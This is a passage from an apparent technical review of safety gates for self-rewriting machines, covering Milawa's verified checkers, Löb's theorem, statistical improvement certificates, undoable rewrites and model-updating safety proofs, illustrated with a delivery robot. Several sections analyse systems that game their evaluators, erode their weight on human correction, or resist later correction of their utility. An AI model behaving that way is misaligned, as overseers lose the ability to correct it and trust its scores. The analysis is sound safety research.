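The fidelity claim does not cover speed or usefulness. Davis and Myreen note that installing a checker that accepts no proofs would be perfectly safe but useless. A Gödel machine would need a proof that switching checkers was worthwhile. In Milawa, people made that judgement, using software that measured which methods were making proofs long. They looked for rules that would greatly shorten later proofs but were simple enough for the current checker to verify.

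Davis and Myreen tested the benefit by writing one proof at every level. The proof shows that Milawa evaluates expressions correctly, for example when it replaces the factorial of 5 with 120. They measured the proof's size in *conses*, the linked pairs in which the programming language Lisp stores data.

| Level | Time to build the proof (minutes) | Size (millions of conses) | Time to check it (minutes) |
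|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed, with more than 25 GB of memory allocated | – | – |
| 2 | 104 | 8,289 | 524 |
| 4 | 38 | 1,117 | 47 |
| 5 | 36 | 1,049 | 52 |
| 7 | 13 | 222 | 31 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 129 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 58 | 7.6 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 27 | 2.7 |

Between Level 2 and Level 11, the proof became about 300 times smaller and checking it became about 190 times faster. This is one proof, and Davis and Myreen warn that the gain varies between proofs. For instance, a level that improves case-splitting hardly helps a proof that consists mostly of rewriting.

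Checking this proof took slightly longer at Level 5 than at Level 4, and slightly longer at Level 10 than at Level 9. A gate that required faster checking for every proof would have rejected both levels, even though they led to a much faster prover.

### How large is Milawa?

Published figures for Milawa differ, mainly because they count different things. The *kernel*, the program that people have to trust at the start, contains the Level 1 checker and the code that processes commands such as *switch*. Myreen and Davis put it at about 2,000 lines, both in their 2011 slides, *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover*, and in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, a shorter paper that predates the 2015 paper of the same title. The 2015 paper gives 1,700 lines, plus another 300 to run the kernel on an ordinary Lisp system. Those 300 lines probably explain the difference, though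 the earlier paper's figure may simply be rounded.

| Part | Size | Reason for different figures |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 checker | 800 lines | – |
| Whole kernel | 1,700 or 2,000 lines | Probably the 300 extra lines for ordinary Lisp |
| Full theorem prover | About 2,000 functions and 100,000 lines | – |
| All the proofs needed to reach Level 11 | 8.4 GB or 4 GB | The smaller file stores repeated parts only once |
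| Time to check those proofs | 16 hours or 5 days | A fast ordinary Lisp system, or a slower verified one |

The proofs cover 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, which fits another description of the material as more than 15,000 proof files. The proofs for Level 2, the first replacement, took up 1.7 GB, although about 80% of their definitions and theorems came from general libraries that later levels could also use. Moore mentions a single 1.9 GB proof near the top of the chain that Davis later found a way to shrink.

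People therefore only had to trust a program less than a fiftieth the length of the full prover. This required gigabytes of proof, even for a system whose behaviour its designers had defined precisely. A learned model would have no comparable definition to start from.

### A soundness proof down to machine code

Davis originally relied on readers to confirm that Level 1 was correct. He and Magnus Myreen later replaced much of this inspection with a proof in HOL4, which has three parts:

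- Milawa's logic is sound, so everything it proves is true.
- The kernel's code follows that logic.
- Jitawa, a Lisp system that Myreen and Davis built for the purpose, runs the kernel's code correctly.

The last part covers about 8,200 lines of machine code, compared with 7,500 in the 2011 slides. Together, the three parts prove that for any input, the running program (Milawa on Jitawa) either stops with an error message or prints only theorems that are true in Milawa's logic.

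"Any input" includes every possible sequence of *switch* commands, so the theorem covers checkers that nobody has written yet. Myreen and Davis proved it with the invariant that every formula the installed checker accepts has a proof in Milawa's logic. This invariant is much like the one for the delivery robot. It holds for the Level 1 checker at the start, and the fidelity claim is enough to show that each switch preserves it.

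The fidelity claim is about the new checker's mathematical definition, but the computer runs Lisp code, so the claim would not be enough if the two could differ. Milawa therefore generates the code from the same definition and doesn't let users redefine existing functions. A new checker also has no access to the command that prints theorems, so it can't print a false one by itself. A self-rewriting machine would need similar protection to ensure that it installs the program the proof is about.

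The work uncovered two minor bugs but no way to prove a false statement. One was a harmless omission from a table. The other let users define functions with malformed parameter lists, which might have caused unpredictable behaviour on an ordinary Lisp system. The proof still assumes that the processor matches its mathematical model. It also relies on the operating system and on a short, unverified program that allocates memory and handles input and output.

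### No new theorems

Every theorem that Level 11 accepts also has a Level 1 proof. Milawa's ten replacements therefore made proofs shorter and checking faster, but they added no theorems to those the logic could prove in principle.

The practical gain can still be large, because a proof that doesn't fit in memory is useless. But a faster checker helps only when a proof exists and the search would otherwise run out of time. If the robot's axioms don't determine whether its corridor has thick carpet, no chain of faithful checkers will prove that a step uses only 1 unit of charge.

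Milawa also leaves part of its gate fixed. The *switch* command replaces the checker, but not the code that processes commands, which includes the rule that every new checker needs a fidelity proof. If the machine wanted to replace this code with a new version that followed the same rule, the Löbian obstacle would return. This is an inference from Löb's theorem, and a checker that accepts everything shows why:

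1. The fidelity claim for this checker says that Level 1 can prove everything, so it amounts to saying that the logic is inconsistent.
2. The new version would install this checker if it had a proof of that claim. To show that the new version is faithful, the machine must therefore prove "if this claim has a proof, it is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the machine would then prove the claim itself, and so prove that its own logic is inconsistent. A sound logic cannot prove that.

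HOL4 can prove that Milawa's rule for switching is reliable because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's. A machine that is to replace even this rule needs extra logical strength of the same kind from the start, for example from the large cardinals that Fallenstein and Kumar assume.

Confidence in Level 1 also has to come from outside Level 1. If its logic were inconsistent, Level 1 could prove the fidelity of every checker, including one that accepts everything, and the *switch* command would install that checker. Davis's readers can look for such a flaw, and the HOL4 proof rules one out if HOL4 is sound. By Gödel's theorem, HOL4's logic cannot prove its own consistency either, so trust in it rests on a stronger logic or on people's judgement.

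## Which guarantees of the Gödel machine are lost, and can any be restored?

A machine with a safety-proof gate can get worse at its job with every rewrite without ever breaking a safety rule. Suppose the delivery robot's proposer scores planners by the battery charge they leave at the end of the day. The present planner delivers 4 parcels a day. After 30 days the proposer installs one that delivers 3 and leaves more charge, and 30 days later it installs one that delivers 2 and leaves still more. All three planners test *b* ≥ *x* + 2 before each outward step, so the gate accepts them all. Over 100 days the robot delivers 30 × 4 + 30 × 3 + 40 × 2 = 290 parcels, compared with the 400 it would have delivered with no rewrites.

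The best planner by this score never leaves the charger. It satisfies the battery invariant and any other constraint that only forbids actions, so adding more prohibitions cannot exclude it.

### Four guarantees that a safety proof does not give

The Gödel machine would reject both replacements, because neither is better than leaving the code alone. A system that doesn't make this comparison can accept a rewrite that doesn't raise expected utility.

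Global optimality is also lost. Under the Global Optimality Theorem, accepting a rewrite is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would find later. A safety proof doesn't compare the rewrite with alternatives, so the gate will accept the 3-parcel planner at nine o'clock even if the proposer would suggest a 5-parcel planner at ten.

Schmidhuber also promises "no local maxima" for accepted rewrites. A local maximum is a version that every small change makes worse, although some larger change would make it much better. Suppose the robot's present code delivers 4 parcels a day and would find a planner on day 10 that delivers 7, for a total of 10 × 4 + 90 × 7 = 670 over 100 days. Another planner is available now and delivers 5 a day, for a total of 500, but every small edit to it makes it worse. A Gödel machine that could prove these facts would wait for the better planner. The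 safety-proof gate accepts the 5-parcel planner, and a proposer that keeps only small edits with higher scores can then never replace it. The proposer is the obstacle, since the gate would also accept the worse versions that lead to the better planner.

The last guarantee lost is that the system stays able to improve. A rewrite could delete the proposer to free memory. The gate would be intact and the robot would still be safe, but nothing would submit another rewrite. A rewrite could also change the proposer's score from parcels delivered to charge remaining, which is how the decline from 4 parcels to 2 might begin. The Gödel machine's target theorem covers both cases because it accounts for a rewrite's effect on all later rewrites.

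### A rising score and falling performance

A better proposer would measure deliveries and install only planners that score higher. This helps, but the measured score can rise at every step while true performance falls, as Moser and colleagues prove with a simple construction in their Proposition 2.

There are *n* tasks, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, where *n* = 2*k*. The true score counts every task that a program eventually solves. The measured score counts only those it solves within *T* steps, as a benchmark with a time limit does. Program *pᵢ* treats task *x* as follows:

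$$p_i(x) = \begin{cases} \text{solve it at once} & \text{if } x < i \\ \text{wait } T+1 \text{ steps, then solve it} & \text{if } i \le x < n-i \\ \text{fail} & \text{if } x \ge n-i \end{cases}$$

Each move from *pᵢ* to *pᵢ₊₁* makes one slow success fast and turns another into a failure. With ten tasks, the programs score as follows:

| Program | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved late | Failed | True score |
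|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p₀* | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| *p₁* | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| *p₂* | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| *p₅* | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that judges the measured score perfectly accepts all five rewrites, and the true score falls by half. The example doesn't require a hostile proposer or a program that refers to itself.

A single rewrite could do more damage than the whole chain. The same gate would accept a program that solves one task quickly and fails the other nine, because its measured score is higher than that of *p₀*, and the true score would drop from 10 to 1. But a high measured score still guarantees a true score at least as high, because every task solved in time also counts toward the true score. The danger is greatest for a program like *p₀*, whose successes nearly all come after the time limit.

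Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the missing successes. They leave open how fast performance can decline if the proposer learns when these longer evaluations take place.

### Rewrites that damage the ability to learn

A change that improves an agent's scores can also make its future learning unreliable. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies learners that can enlarge the set of predictors they choose from.

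Suppose the robot uses the time of day, *x*, to predict whether a customer will be at home. It answers yes when the polynomial *w₀* + *w₁x* + … + *w_d xᵈ* is positive, and it learns the weights from past visits. A rewrite may raise the degree *d* by one. The new family contains all the old predictors, so its best fit to past visits is at least as good. But a polynomial of degree 19 can match any record of 20 visits at different times, even if the outcomes were random, so a perfect fit to those visits is no evidence that the robot will predict the next one correctly.

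The *VC dimension* of a family measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible pattern of yes and no, which is *d* + 1 for these polynomials. A family is *distribution-free learnable* if some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to its best predictor with high probability, whatever process generates the examples. Let *G* be the union of all the families that a machine can reach through accepted rewrites. Wang and colleagues show that *G* is learnable in this sense if and only if

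$$\mathrm{VC}(G) \le K \quad \text{for some finite } K$$

The paper then gives conditions under which rewrites destroy learnability. From every family the machine can reach, some rewrite raises the VC dimension by at least 1 without worsening the best fit to the current data. The machine's utility never falls when the fit improves, and it includes a bonus that grows with VC dimension. Each such rewrite then provably raises utility immediately, so the gate accepts it. After *t* such rewrites, the VC dimension has risen by at least *t*, so it has no finite limit *K*.

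The proof depends heavily on the bonus. A machine whose utility measured only its fit to 20 visits would gain nothing from raising the degree once the fit was perfect, so it would stop until new visits worsened the fit. Wang and colleagues reply that the limit on *G* matters with or without a bonus, since any rule that permits unlimited growth can cross it. Learning can still succeed in practice without the guarantee. As they acknowledge, modern neural networks often predict far better than worst-case theory suggests.

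This decline isn't specific to gates that require safety proofs, because the gate in the theorem requires a proof of higher utility. But that gate compares only immediate utility, while the Gödel machine's target theorem compares whole futures. If utility is simply future reward, the target theorem would account for reward lost to later bad predictions.

Shrinking a learner can be as harmful as enlarging it. Wang and colleagues consider the task of learning which whole-number threshold separates "no" from "yes". The family of such thresholds has a VC dimension of only 1, but a learner reduced to a fixed number of memory states cannot learn it in general, because it has too few states to represent every possible threshold. A gate that requires a proof of safety could easily accept the rewrite that reduces the learner's memory in this way.

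The same researchers extend the point to human correction in a position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). They describe a learner that responds to both task reward and correction, and whose rewrites gradually reduce the weight on correction. It may behave just as well in tests while that weight falls. If each rewrite halves the weight, about a thousandth of it remains after ten rewrites. The researchers propose minimum standards for the ability to learn, and reserves of capacity that ordinary optimisation may not use.

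A safety-proof gate could enforce some of these limits, although this is an inference. "The polynomial's degree never exceeds 10", "the weight on correction never falls below 0.1" and "the proposer gets at least an hour of computing time each day" all concern the machine's own state. They preserve the means of improvement but don't guarantee that the proposer will find an improvement.

The limit on VC dimension must apply to the whole union *G*. A family with only one predictor has VC dimension 0, but the union of all such families can label any points in any pattern.

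Wang and colleagues combine a limit of this kind with a test on separate validation data. The test accepts a rewrite only if the new predictor's measured error is lower than the old one's by at least 2*ε* + *τ*, where *ε* allows for sampling error and *τ* is the required gain. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then reduces the true error by at least *τ*. The test can be very strict. The formula for *ε* contains an unspecified constant, but if the constant equals 1, a VC limit of 11, 10,000 validation examples and a 1% risk give an *ε* of about 0.04. A rewrite must then cut the measured error by about 8 percentage points plus *τ*. The guarantee also requires the gate to stay fixed, or to accept only replacements that preserve the same limit.

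### A statistical certificate of improvement

Statistical Gödel Machines restore a weaker form of one lost guarantee, that every accepted rewrite raises expected utility. Wu and colleagues replace the proof of higher utility with a test on fresh data. The proposer may choose a candidate in any way, but the system must freeze the candidate before collecting the evidence used to decide whether to install it.

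The evidence consists of paired comparisons. Each one scores the candidate and the current version on the same new example and records the difference *Xᵢ*, between −1 and 1. One form of the certificate treats these differences as a series of bets. It starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction *λ* on the candidate each time, so that after *n* comparisons it has

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i)$$

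The gate accepts the candidate if this sum ever reaches 1/*α*. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are not favourable, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever reaching 1/*α* to *α*. The gate can therefore check the sum at any time without increasing the risk of accepting such a candidate. With *λ* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.025, the sum must grow to 40 units, which takes 21 wins in a row or a longer run with some losses.

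A fixed *α* would let the risk accumulate over repeated attempts. Wu and colleagues instead share a total error budget *δ* among all attempts, for example by giving attempt *k* the level

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

Most terms cancel when the levels are added, so their total never exceeds *δ*. With *δ* = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. Failed attempts also use up their share. The probability that the machine *ever* installs a candidate no better than its predecessor is then at most 5%, however the proposer chooses its candidates. If the machine uses the same score throughout, there is at least a 95% probability that every accepted rewrite raises it.

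This guarantee concerns the expected score on a specified kind of example and doesn't compare whole futures. The system can still get stuck at a local maximum, because the gate rejects any version that is temporarily worse, even if it would lead to a better one.

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that estimates integrals by dividing an interval into parts. Each rewrite changes the number of parts, and the score is the share of 36 test functions that the program integrates accurately enough. They also simulated a machine whose candidates are beneficial, useless or harmful in known proportions. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Performance in the simulation has no natural unit.

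| Experiment | Rule for accepting | Runs with a non-improving rewrite | Final performance | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrals | Eight comparisons, no certificate | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Integrals | 5% risk for each attempt | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Integrals | Shared error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Simulation, largest gains 0.25 | 5% risk for each attempt | 3.95% | 1.303 | 5,960 |
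| Simulation, largest gains 0.25 | Shared error budget | 0.15% | 1.254 | 7,135 |
| Simulation, largest gains 0.10 | 5% risk for each attempt | 3.95% | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| Simulation, largest gains 0.10 | Shared error budget | 0.15% | 0.031 | 6,737 |

The certificate clearly improved on the quick test for integrals, but it took about nine times as much computation. But when Wu and colleagues required ten times the accuracy, the quick test made no mistakes and reached the same final score as the certificate with less than a third of the computation.

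The shared budget showed no practical advantage over allowing a 5% risk for each attempt. In the simulation with small gains, it reduced final performance by about three quarters. Nearly all the additional mistakes it prevented were rewrites that changed nothing, so preventing them helped little. The loss was partly due to the choice of test, because a stake of 0.2 tends to lose money when the true gain is 0.10. But no test could have done well under these limits. At the tenth attempt, even the best possible test with 512 comparisons would accept a rewrite with a true gain of 0.10 less than 15% of the time.

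They also ran the gate on a neural network that classifies photographs into 100 categories. In the first round, the proposer trained three copies of the network at different learning rates and submitted the best. On 25,000 random comparisons, the candidate alone was right 3,941 times and the current network alone 954 times, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate came from further training of the accepted network. It had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but it alone was right 401 times and the accepted network alone 405 times, so the gate refused it. On separate images, the accepted rewrite raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the refused one would have added 0.04 percentage points.

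This shows that the procedure works on a real network, but two attempts are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues now treat their earlier, longer learning runs as exploratory, because the surviving records do not confirm that those rewrites passed a valid test.

### How much evidence the robot would need

For a version of the test with a fixed number of comparisons, Wu and colleagues give a number that is enough to accept a true gain *μ* with probability at least 1 − *β*:

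$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

Suppose the delivery robot never delivers more than 10 parcels a day, and its score is the day's deliveries divided by 10. The planner that groups parcels raises the average from 4 to 5 deliveries, so *μ* = 0.1. For a 90% chance of accepting the planner, the formula gives about 2,400 paired days at the first attempt and about 5,000 at the hundredth. The small gain therefore accounts for more of the required days than the error budget does. A more efficient test would need fewer days, but the robot has only 100 left.

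A simulator could run through thousands of days in a few minutes, but it would also have to simulate the customers, which requires the same knowledge of demand that the utility proof lacked.

A summable error budget can also end improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt may use at most *N* new observations, each either +1 or −1, the expected number of acceptances is at most 2ᴺ*δ*. This is finite, so even a machine that runs forever almost surely stops accepting rewrites at some point. For *N* = 512, the bound is far too large to be useful for estimating when. Letting later attempts collect more evidence can avoid this outcome.

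### Keeping the old version restorable

A machine that can't predict whether a rewrite will help can at least keep the ability to undo it. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes reversibility a condition for accepting changes to an agent's *harness*, the prompts, tools and settings around a language model.

Undoing a change requires information that the change may destroy. If a rewrite raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new settings contain only the 60, so the system must record the 30 beforehand and have a recovery program that restores it. EvoUndo runs each change and its recovery program from many starting states, and accepts the change only if recovery works in at least 19 of 20 cases in each of two hidden groups.

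Sah and colleagues asked a language model for one change on each of 600 tasks. Of these changes, 478 improved the agent's capability, but 197 of those failed the recovery check. A gate that tested only capability would have accepted all 197. The standard repair methods fixed none of them using the original set of recovery commands. With a larger set that could also restore files and the order of processing steps, the model repaired 180 without altering the improvements.

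Restoring saved copies worked better than EvoUndo wherever the system could make them. In tests where a later change had affected other parts of the harness, restoring copies of the affected parts succeeded in all 300 cases, while EvoUndo succeeded in 243. When the later change affected the same parts, copies succeeded in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the copies failed. EvoUndo also doesn't cover effects outside the modelled harness, such as a message already sent to another company's service.

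The delivery robot only needs a stored copy of its old planner to be able to switch back, and the gate can prove the safety property that nothing ever overwrites this copy. The old planner's safety proof remains valid, so the gate only has to check that the robot is in a suitable state when it switches back. But, as in any trial, the robot loses deliveries before it detects that a new planner is worse. If deliveries fall from 4 a day to 2 and the robot takes ten days to detect this, it delivers 20 fewer parcels.

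### Progress as a deadline

A performance target with a deadline is a safety property, and it can rule out the planner that never leaves the charger. The gate can then use an invariant to prove progress, just as it does to prove that the battery lasts.

Suppose the robot must deliver every parcel ordered before noon by midnight. It moves one step a minute, the furthest door is 10 steps away, and a recharge takes at most 20 minutes. One delivery with a recharge therefore takes at most 40 minutes. Let *t* be the number of minutes until midnight, *n* the number of parcels still waiting at the charger, and *r* the most minutes that the current trip and recharge can still take. The invariant is

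$$t \ge r + 40n$$

- While the robot is working, *t* and *r* both fall by 1 each minute, so the invariant still holds.
- When it starts a new trip, *n* falls by 1 and *r* rises from 0 to at most 40.
- When it waits at the charger with a full battery, only *t* falls, so it may wait only if *t* ≥ *r* + 40*n* + 1.
- At midnight *t* = 0, so *n* and *r* must also be 0, and the robot has delivered every parcel.

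If the robot is fully charged at noon, it has 720 minutes, so the proof holds for up to 18 orders. With four orders, it needs at most 160 minutes and has 560 to spare. The grouping planner can spend that time waiting for neighbours to order together. When those 560 minutes run out, the fallback delivers the remaining parcels one by one.

This fallback has to be a working delivery planner, whereas the battery fallback only had to send the robot home. The proof also needs additional axioms stating that customers never place more than 18 orders before noon and that nothing blocks the corridor. A box in the corridor could make the deadline impossible to meet, but the battery invariant would still hold because the robot could turn back. If the robot may refuse orders, a planner that refuses them all meets every deadline, and the original problem returns.

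### A proved floor on performance

A floor on average performance is closer to the Gödel machine's requirement. The gate could accept a planner only if it comes with proofs that it is safe and that its expected deliveries are at least 3.5 a day. This floor would have stopped the decline from 4 parcels to 3. The gate can preserve the fact that the installed planner has a valid proof of the floor from one rewrite to the next, because that is a condition on the machine's state, even though expected deliveries are not a safety property. This is an inference from the induction over versions.

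The gate again needs an axiom about demand, but a weaker one. The grouping planner beats the present planner only if neighbours order together on more than half of all days, but it meets the floor if they do so on 37.5% of days, which gives an average of 2 + 4 × 0.375 = 3.5 parcels a day. Proving that a planner meets the floor therefore restores part of the utility guarantee with only part of the work, also because the proof concerns one planner at a time and requires no prediction of what the proposer might find later.

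The performance floor must stay fixed, because if each planner only had to reach 90% of its predecessor's performance, seven rewrites could cut deliveries by more than half. Milawa avoids a similar problem by comparing every new checker with the first one. The proof must also account for deliveries lost to switching. If each switch loses one delivery and the proposer switches every day, planners that would otherwise average 3.5 deliveries a day average only 2.5.

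### What the original guarantees were worth

The Gödel machine's guarantees apply only to rewrites it has proved useful, and only if its axioms are true. Without an axiom about demand, the robot could not prove that a new planner would be better, so it would keep its present one and deliver 400 parcels in 100 days. Its guarantees would hold trivially, because it would accept no rewrites.

A machine with a safety-proof gate and a stored copy of its old planner can take a chance. Suppose each new planner delivers either 5 parcels a day or 3, and a fraction *q* of them deliver 5. If the robot keeps whatever it installs, a good planner gains 100 parcels over 100 days and a bad one loses 100, so a rewrite is worthwhile on average only if *q* > 1/2. If it goes back to the old planner after ten bad days, a bad planner loses only 10. The average gain is then

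$$100q - 10(1 - q)$$

which is positive whenever *q* > 1/11, or about 9%.

This assumes that ten days are enough to tell the two kinds of planner apart, which they usually are for the grouping planner. If neighbours order together on three days in four, independently from day to day, its ten-day total falls below the old planner's 40 only about 2% of the time. Smaller gains need longer trials. Nobody has proved that the proposer's *q* is above 9%, and if it is lower, the robot would do better with the Gödel machine's gate, which rejects all of these planners.

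## What happens when the proof's model or specification is wrong?

A machine can do harm even if every safety proof its gate accepts is correct. The model of the machine and its environment may be false, the safety constraints may leave out a harm, or the checker that runs may differ from the one its designers verified. Another proof from the same specification wouldn't reveal any of these mistakes.

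### A false model

*SEAR* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) had language models write control programs for simulated robot arms, then tested the programs on arms with hidden hardware faults. Each program located objects from camera images by assuming that the camera was in its usual place. Under seven kinds of fault that did not move this camera, the programs succeeded 90% of the time, because they located the object again before every move. When the camera had moved, they succeeded only 9% of the time, because they never checked its position. These programs had no safety proofs, but a proof that the arm never hits anything would have needed the same assumption about the camera.

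A rewrite can also make a true model false. Suppose the delivery robot's designers measured its battery use at the current planner's speed and wrote the axiom that a step uses at most 1 unit. A new planner drives faster, so each step uses 1.5 units, but the gate still relies on the axiom and accepts the planner. At distance 6 with 8 units, the planner's test *b* ≥ *x* + 2 allows another step outward. That leaves the robot at distance 7 with 6.5 units, too few to get home even at the old speed.

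*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, recommends recording which versions of the other components each safety check covered, and treating the check as out of date when any of them changes. The robot's designers could also write a more careful axiom, that a step uses at most 1 unit *at the old speed*. The gate would then require a proof that the new planner never drives faster than that.

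### A harm that the constraints leave out

When Wang and colleagues moved from simulation to physical robots, one grasp squeezed a real banana, and practice wore through a gripper's rubbing surfaces. A proof that the arm never hits the table would not have ruled out either problem, and restoring the old software would not have repaired the damage. Luo and colleagues point out that a safeguard gives no protection against a hazard missing from its representation, whether engineers derived the safeguard from formal rules or trained it on examples of failure.

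### A checker that differs from the verified one

*MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that revises its own method of detecting faked medical images. An acceptance test compares performance with and without each proposed change. A five-character mistake in the test's scoring code put arguments in the wrong order, so the two versions always tied and every proposal passed for a whole batch of runs. The main evaluation did not reveal the mistake because it used different code, and its scores looked normal.

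To fix this, the researchers check the test itself. The version without the change must reproduce at least 70% of the predictions already known to be correct, or the system treats that round's results as unreliable. Regularly submitting a change known to be harmful would also have exposed this bug, because the test would have accepted the change.

Bukatin adds that the people running a verification tool may make mistakes, the tool may be defective, or its logic may be inconsistent. He concludes that proofs greatly increase reliability but don't replace testing and run-time checks. He also thinks researchers have focused too much on the Löbian obstacle, which is only one of many reasons a proof can fail to guarantee safety. This criticism seems fair for a machine that never replaces its checker, since the obstacle doesn't affect such a machine.

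### Why a search for high scores makes omissions worse

Suppose the delivery robot's constraints cover its battery but not the people in its corridor. Of the planners that the gate accepts, 99% wait for people to pass and deliver at most 5 parcels a day. The other 1% push past people and deliver 6 a day.

If the proposer installed an accepted planner at random, it would choose one that pushes people 1% of the time. But if it tries *k* accepted planners and keeps the one with the most deliveries, it chooses a pushing planner whenever it has found at least one. The probability is

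$$1 - 0.99^k$$

which is about 10% for 10 planners, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The proposer doesn't need to know anything about people, and the gate makes no mistakes. All the accepted planners do keep the battery charged.

The search selects pushing only because pushing saves time. If a planner's paint colour upset people without affecting deliveries, a longer search would be no more likely to choose it. If a harm reduced deliveries, the search would tend to reject it. The dangerous omissions are therefore harms that a machine can cause by saving time, energy or effort, and being careful usually takes some of each.

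False models have the same weakness. Luo and colleagues describe PlayWorld, in which a robot's controller trains inside a learned model of the world. With prolonged training, the model's predicted reward can keep rising while the real robot succeeds less often, because the controller specialises in the model's small prediction errors. The review also cites a simulated study in which changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, yet the robot never succeeded at the target task. The agent had partly learned to exploit its evaluator's errors.

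A utility proof offers no protection if the utility function contains the same omission. If utility is just the number of parcels delivered, a Gödel machine with suitable axioms about demand can prove that the planner that pushes people is better, and will then install that planner. The machine would also resist a later correction, because it evaluates any new utility function by the current one, and a penalty for pushing people would reduce deliveries.

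However, a Gödel machine would probably take longer to find the pushing planner, because few rewrites come with the proof it requires. Removing the utility proof lets a machine find both useful rewrites and the gaps in its constraints sooner.

### Changing a model together with its proof

The main technical reply to false models is to start with several models and let observations rule some of them out. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach for machines whose software controls something physical, such as a car. Each of their models comes with a proof of a formula of the form

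$$\mathit{init} \rightarrow [(\mathit{ctrl};\, \mathit{plant})^*]\, \mathit{safe}$$

Here *ctrl* is the control program, and *plant* is a set of differential equations for the physical world. The formula means that if the system starts in a state satisfying *init*, and the program and the physical world alternate any number of times, the system is always in a state satisfying *safe*.

A *verification-preserving model update* takes a model and its proof and produces a new model with a new proof. It usually has to change the equations, the control program and the proof together. For the delivery robot, an update could replace the cost of 1 unit per step with *c* units:

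| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a step | 1 | *c* |
| Invariant | *b* ≥ *x* | *b* ≥ *cx* |
| Condition for a step outward | *b* ≥ *x* + 2 | *b* ≥ *c*(*x* + 2) |

The old proof still works line by line. For example, a step home reduces both *b* and *cx* by *c*, so it preserves the new invariant.

Fulton and Platzer built a small library of such updates. One adds an unknown disturbance to the equations and gives the controller a larger safety margin. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, and makes the controller keep its distance from the whole circle. A third starts without a model. If the system's equations are simple enough, it derives them from recorded data, then builds a matching controller and safety proof.

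Computing these updates is slow, so engineers would normally do it before the machine runs. They then give the machine the whole set of models. At each step, the machine:

1. discards every model that is inconsistent with what it has just observed;
2. finds the actions that are safe according to all the remaining models;
3. chooses freely among those actions, using any learning algorithm.

Fulton and Platzer call this *µlearning*. They prove that the machine always stays safe if one of the original models is accurate and there is always at least one action that is safe according to all the remaining models. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so the machine never discards it. Every action the machine takes must therefore be safe according to the accurate model, and so safe in reality.

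Suppose the robot starts with 20 units of charge and has three models, in which each step uses 1, 2 and 3 units respectively. All three permit the first step outward. If that step uses 1 unit, the robot discards the other two models and can travel out to distance 10. If it kept all three, it would have to turn back at distance 4.

An active version of the algorithm sometimes requires an action that will rule out a false model. If every false model can always be ruled out by some action that is safe under all the remaining models, the probability that any false model remains tends to zero.

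### What the experiments tested

Fulton and Platzer tested µlearning on a simulated car that adjusts its speed to the car in front. An unknown factor, which changed only between episodes, multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, µlearning had 204 fewer crashes and earned more reward than an earlier method that used a single model. µlearning broke no safety constraint in any episode.

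In a second simulation, a car had to cross a junction and then avoid a pedestrian, who might stay on the pavement or step onto a crossing. The car restored its full set of models before each part of the journey, because a model that was wrong about the junction could be right about the pedestrian.

These experiments confirm that the method works when the set contains an accurate model, but they don't show how often engineers would manage to include one. Fulton and Platzer also translated the verified monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs didn't cover the Python code. They point out that an existing verified compiler for such models would remove this gap.

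### When every model is false

Suppose the robot's corridor is bare up to distance 9, but the next step crosses a carpet and costs 2 units. After its first step, the robot keeps only the model in which every step costs 1 unit. It reaches distance 9 with 11 units, and the model permits one more step. The robot is then at distance 10 with 9 units, but it needs 11 to get home. All three original models were false, because each assumed that the cost per step never changes.

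The carpet also contradicts the last remaining model, which leaves the set of models empty. In the published algorithm, every action then counts as safe because no models are left to rule it out. A designer should make an empty set trigger the fallback instead, although by then the fallback may be too late.

The designers could add a model in which each step uses at most 2 units and the amount may vary. This model would have kept the robot safe, but no number of steps on bare floor could ever contradict it, so the robot would always have to turn back at distance 6, as it did when its designers allowed for carpet from the start.

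A self-rewriting machine could use the same method to revise its axioms, although this is an inference. An unproven proposer could add models freely, because each new model can only reduce the set of permitted actions. Only an observation could remove a model. But a proposer that kept adding very pessimistic models could leave the machine with no permitted action at all, a case the safety theorem doesn't cover.

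### One proof for a whole range of models

A finite set of models is awkward when the unknown quantity could have any value in a range. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives one safety proof that covers all possible bounds on that quantity. The machine then narrows the bounds as it collects measurements, and a monitor called a *shield* overrides unsafe actions.

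One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. If the controller commands an acceleration *u*, the train's real acceleration is *θu* + *φ*, where *θ* and *φ* are unknown. Let *B* be the strongest braking command. From speed *v*, the train can certainly stop within

$$\frac{v^2}{2(\theta_{\min} B - \varphi_{\max})}$$

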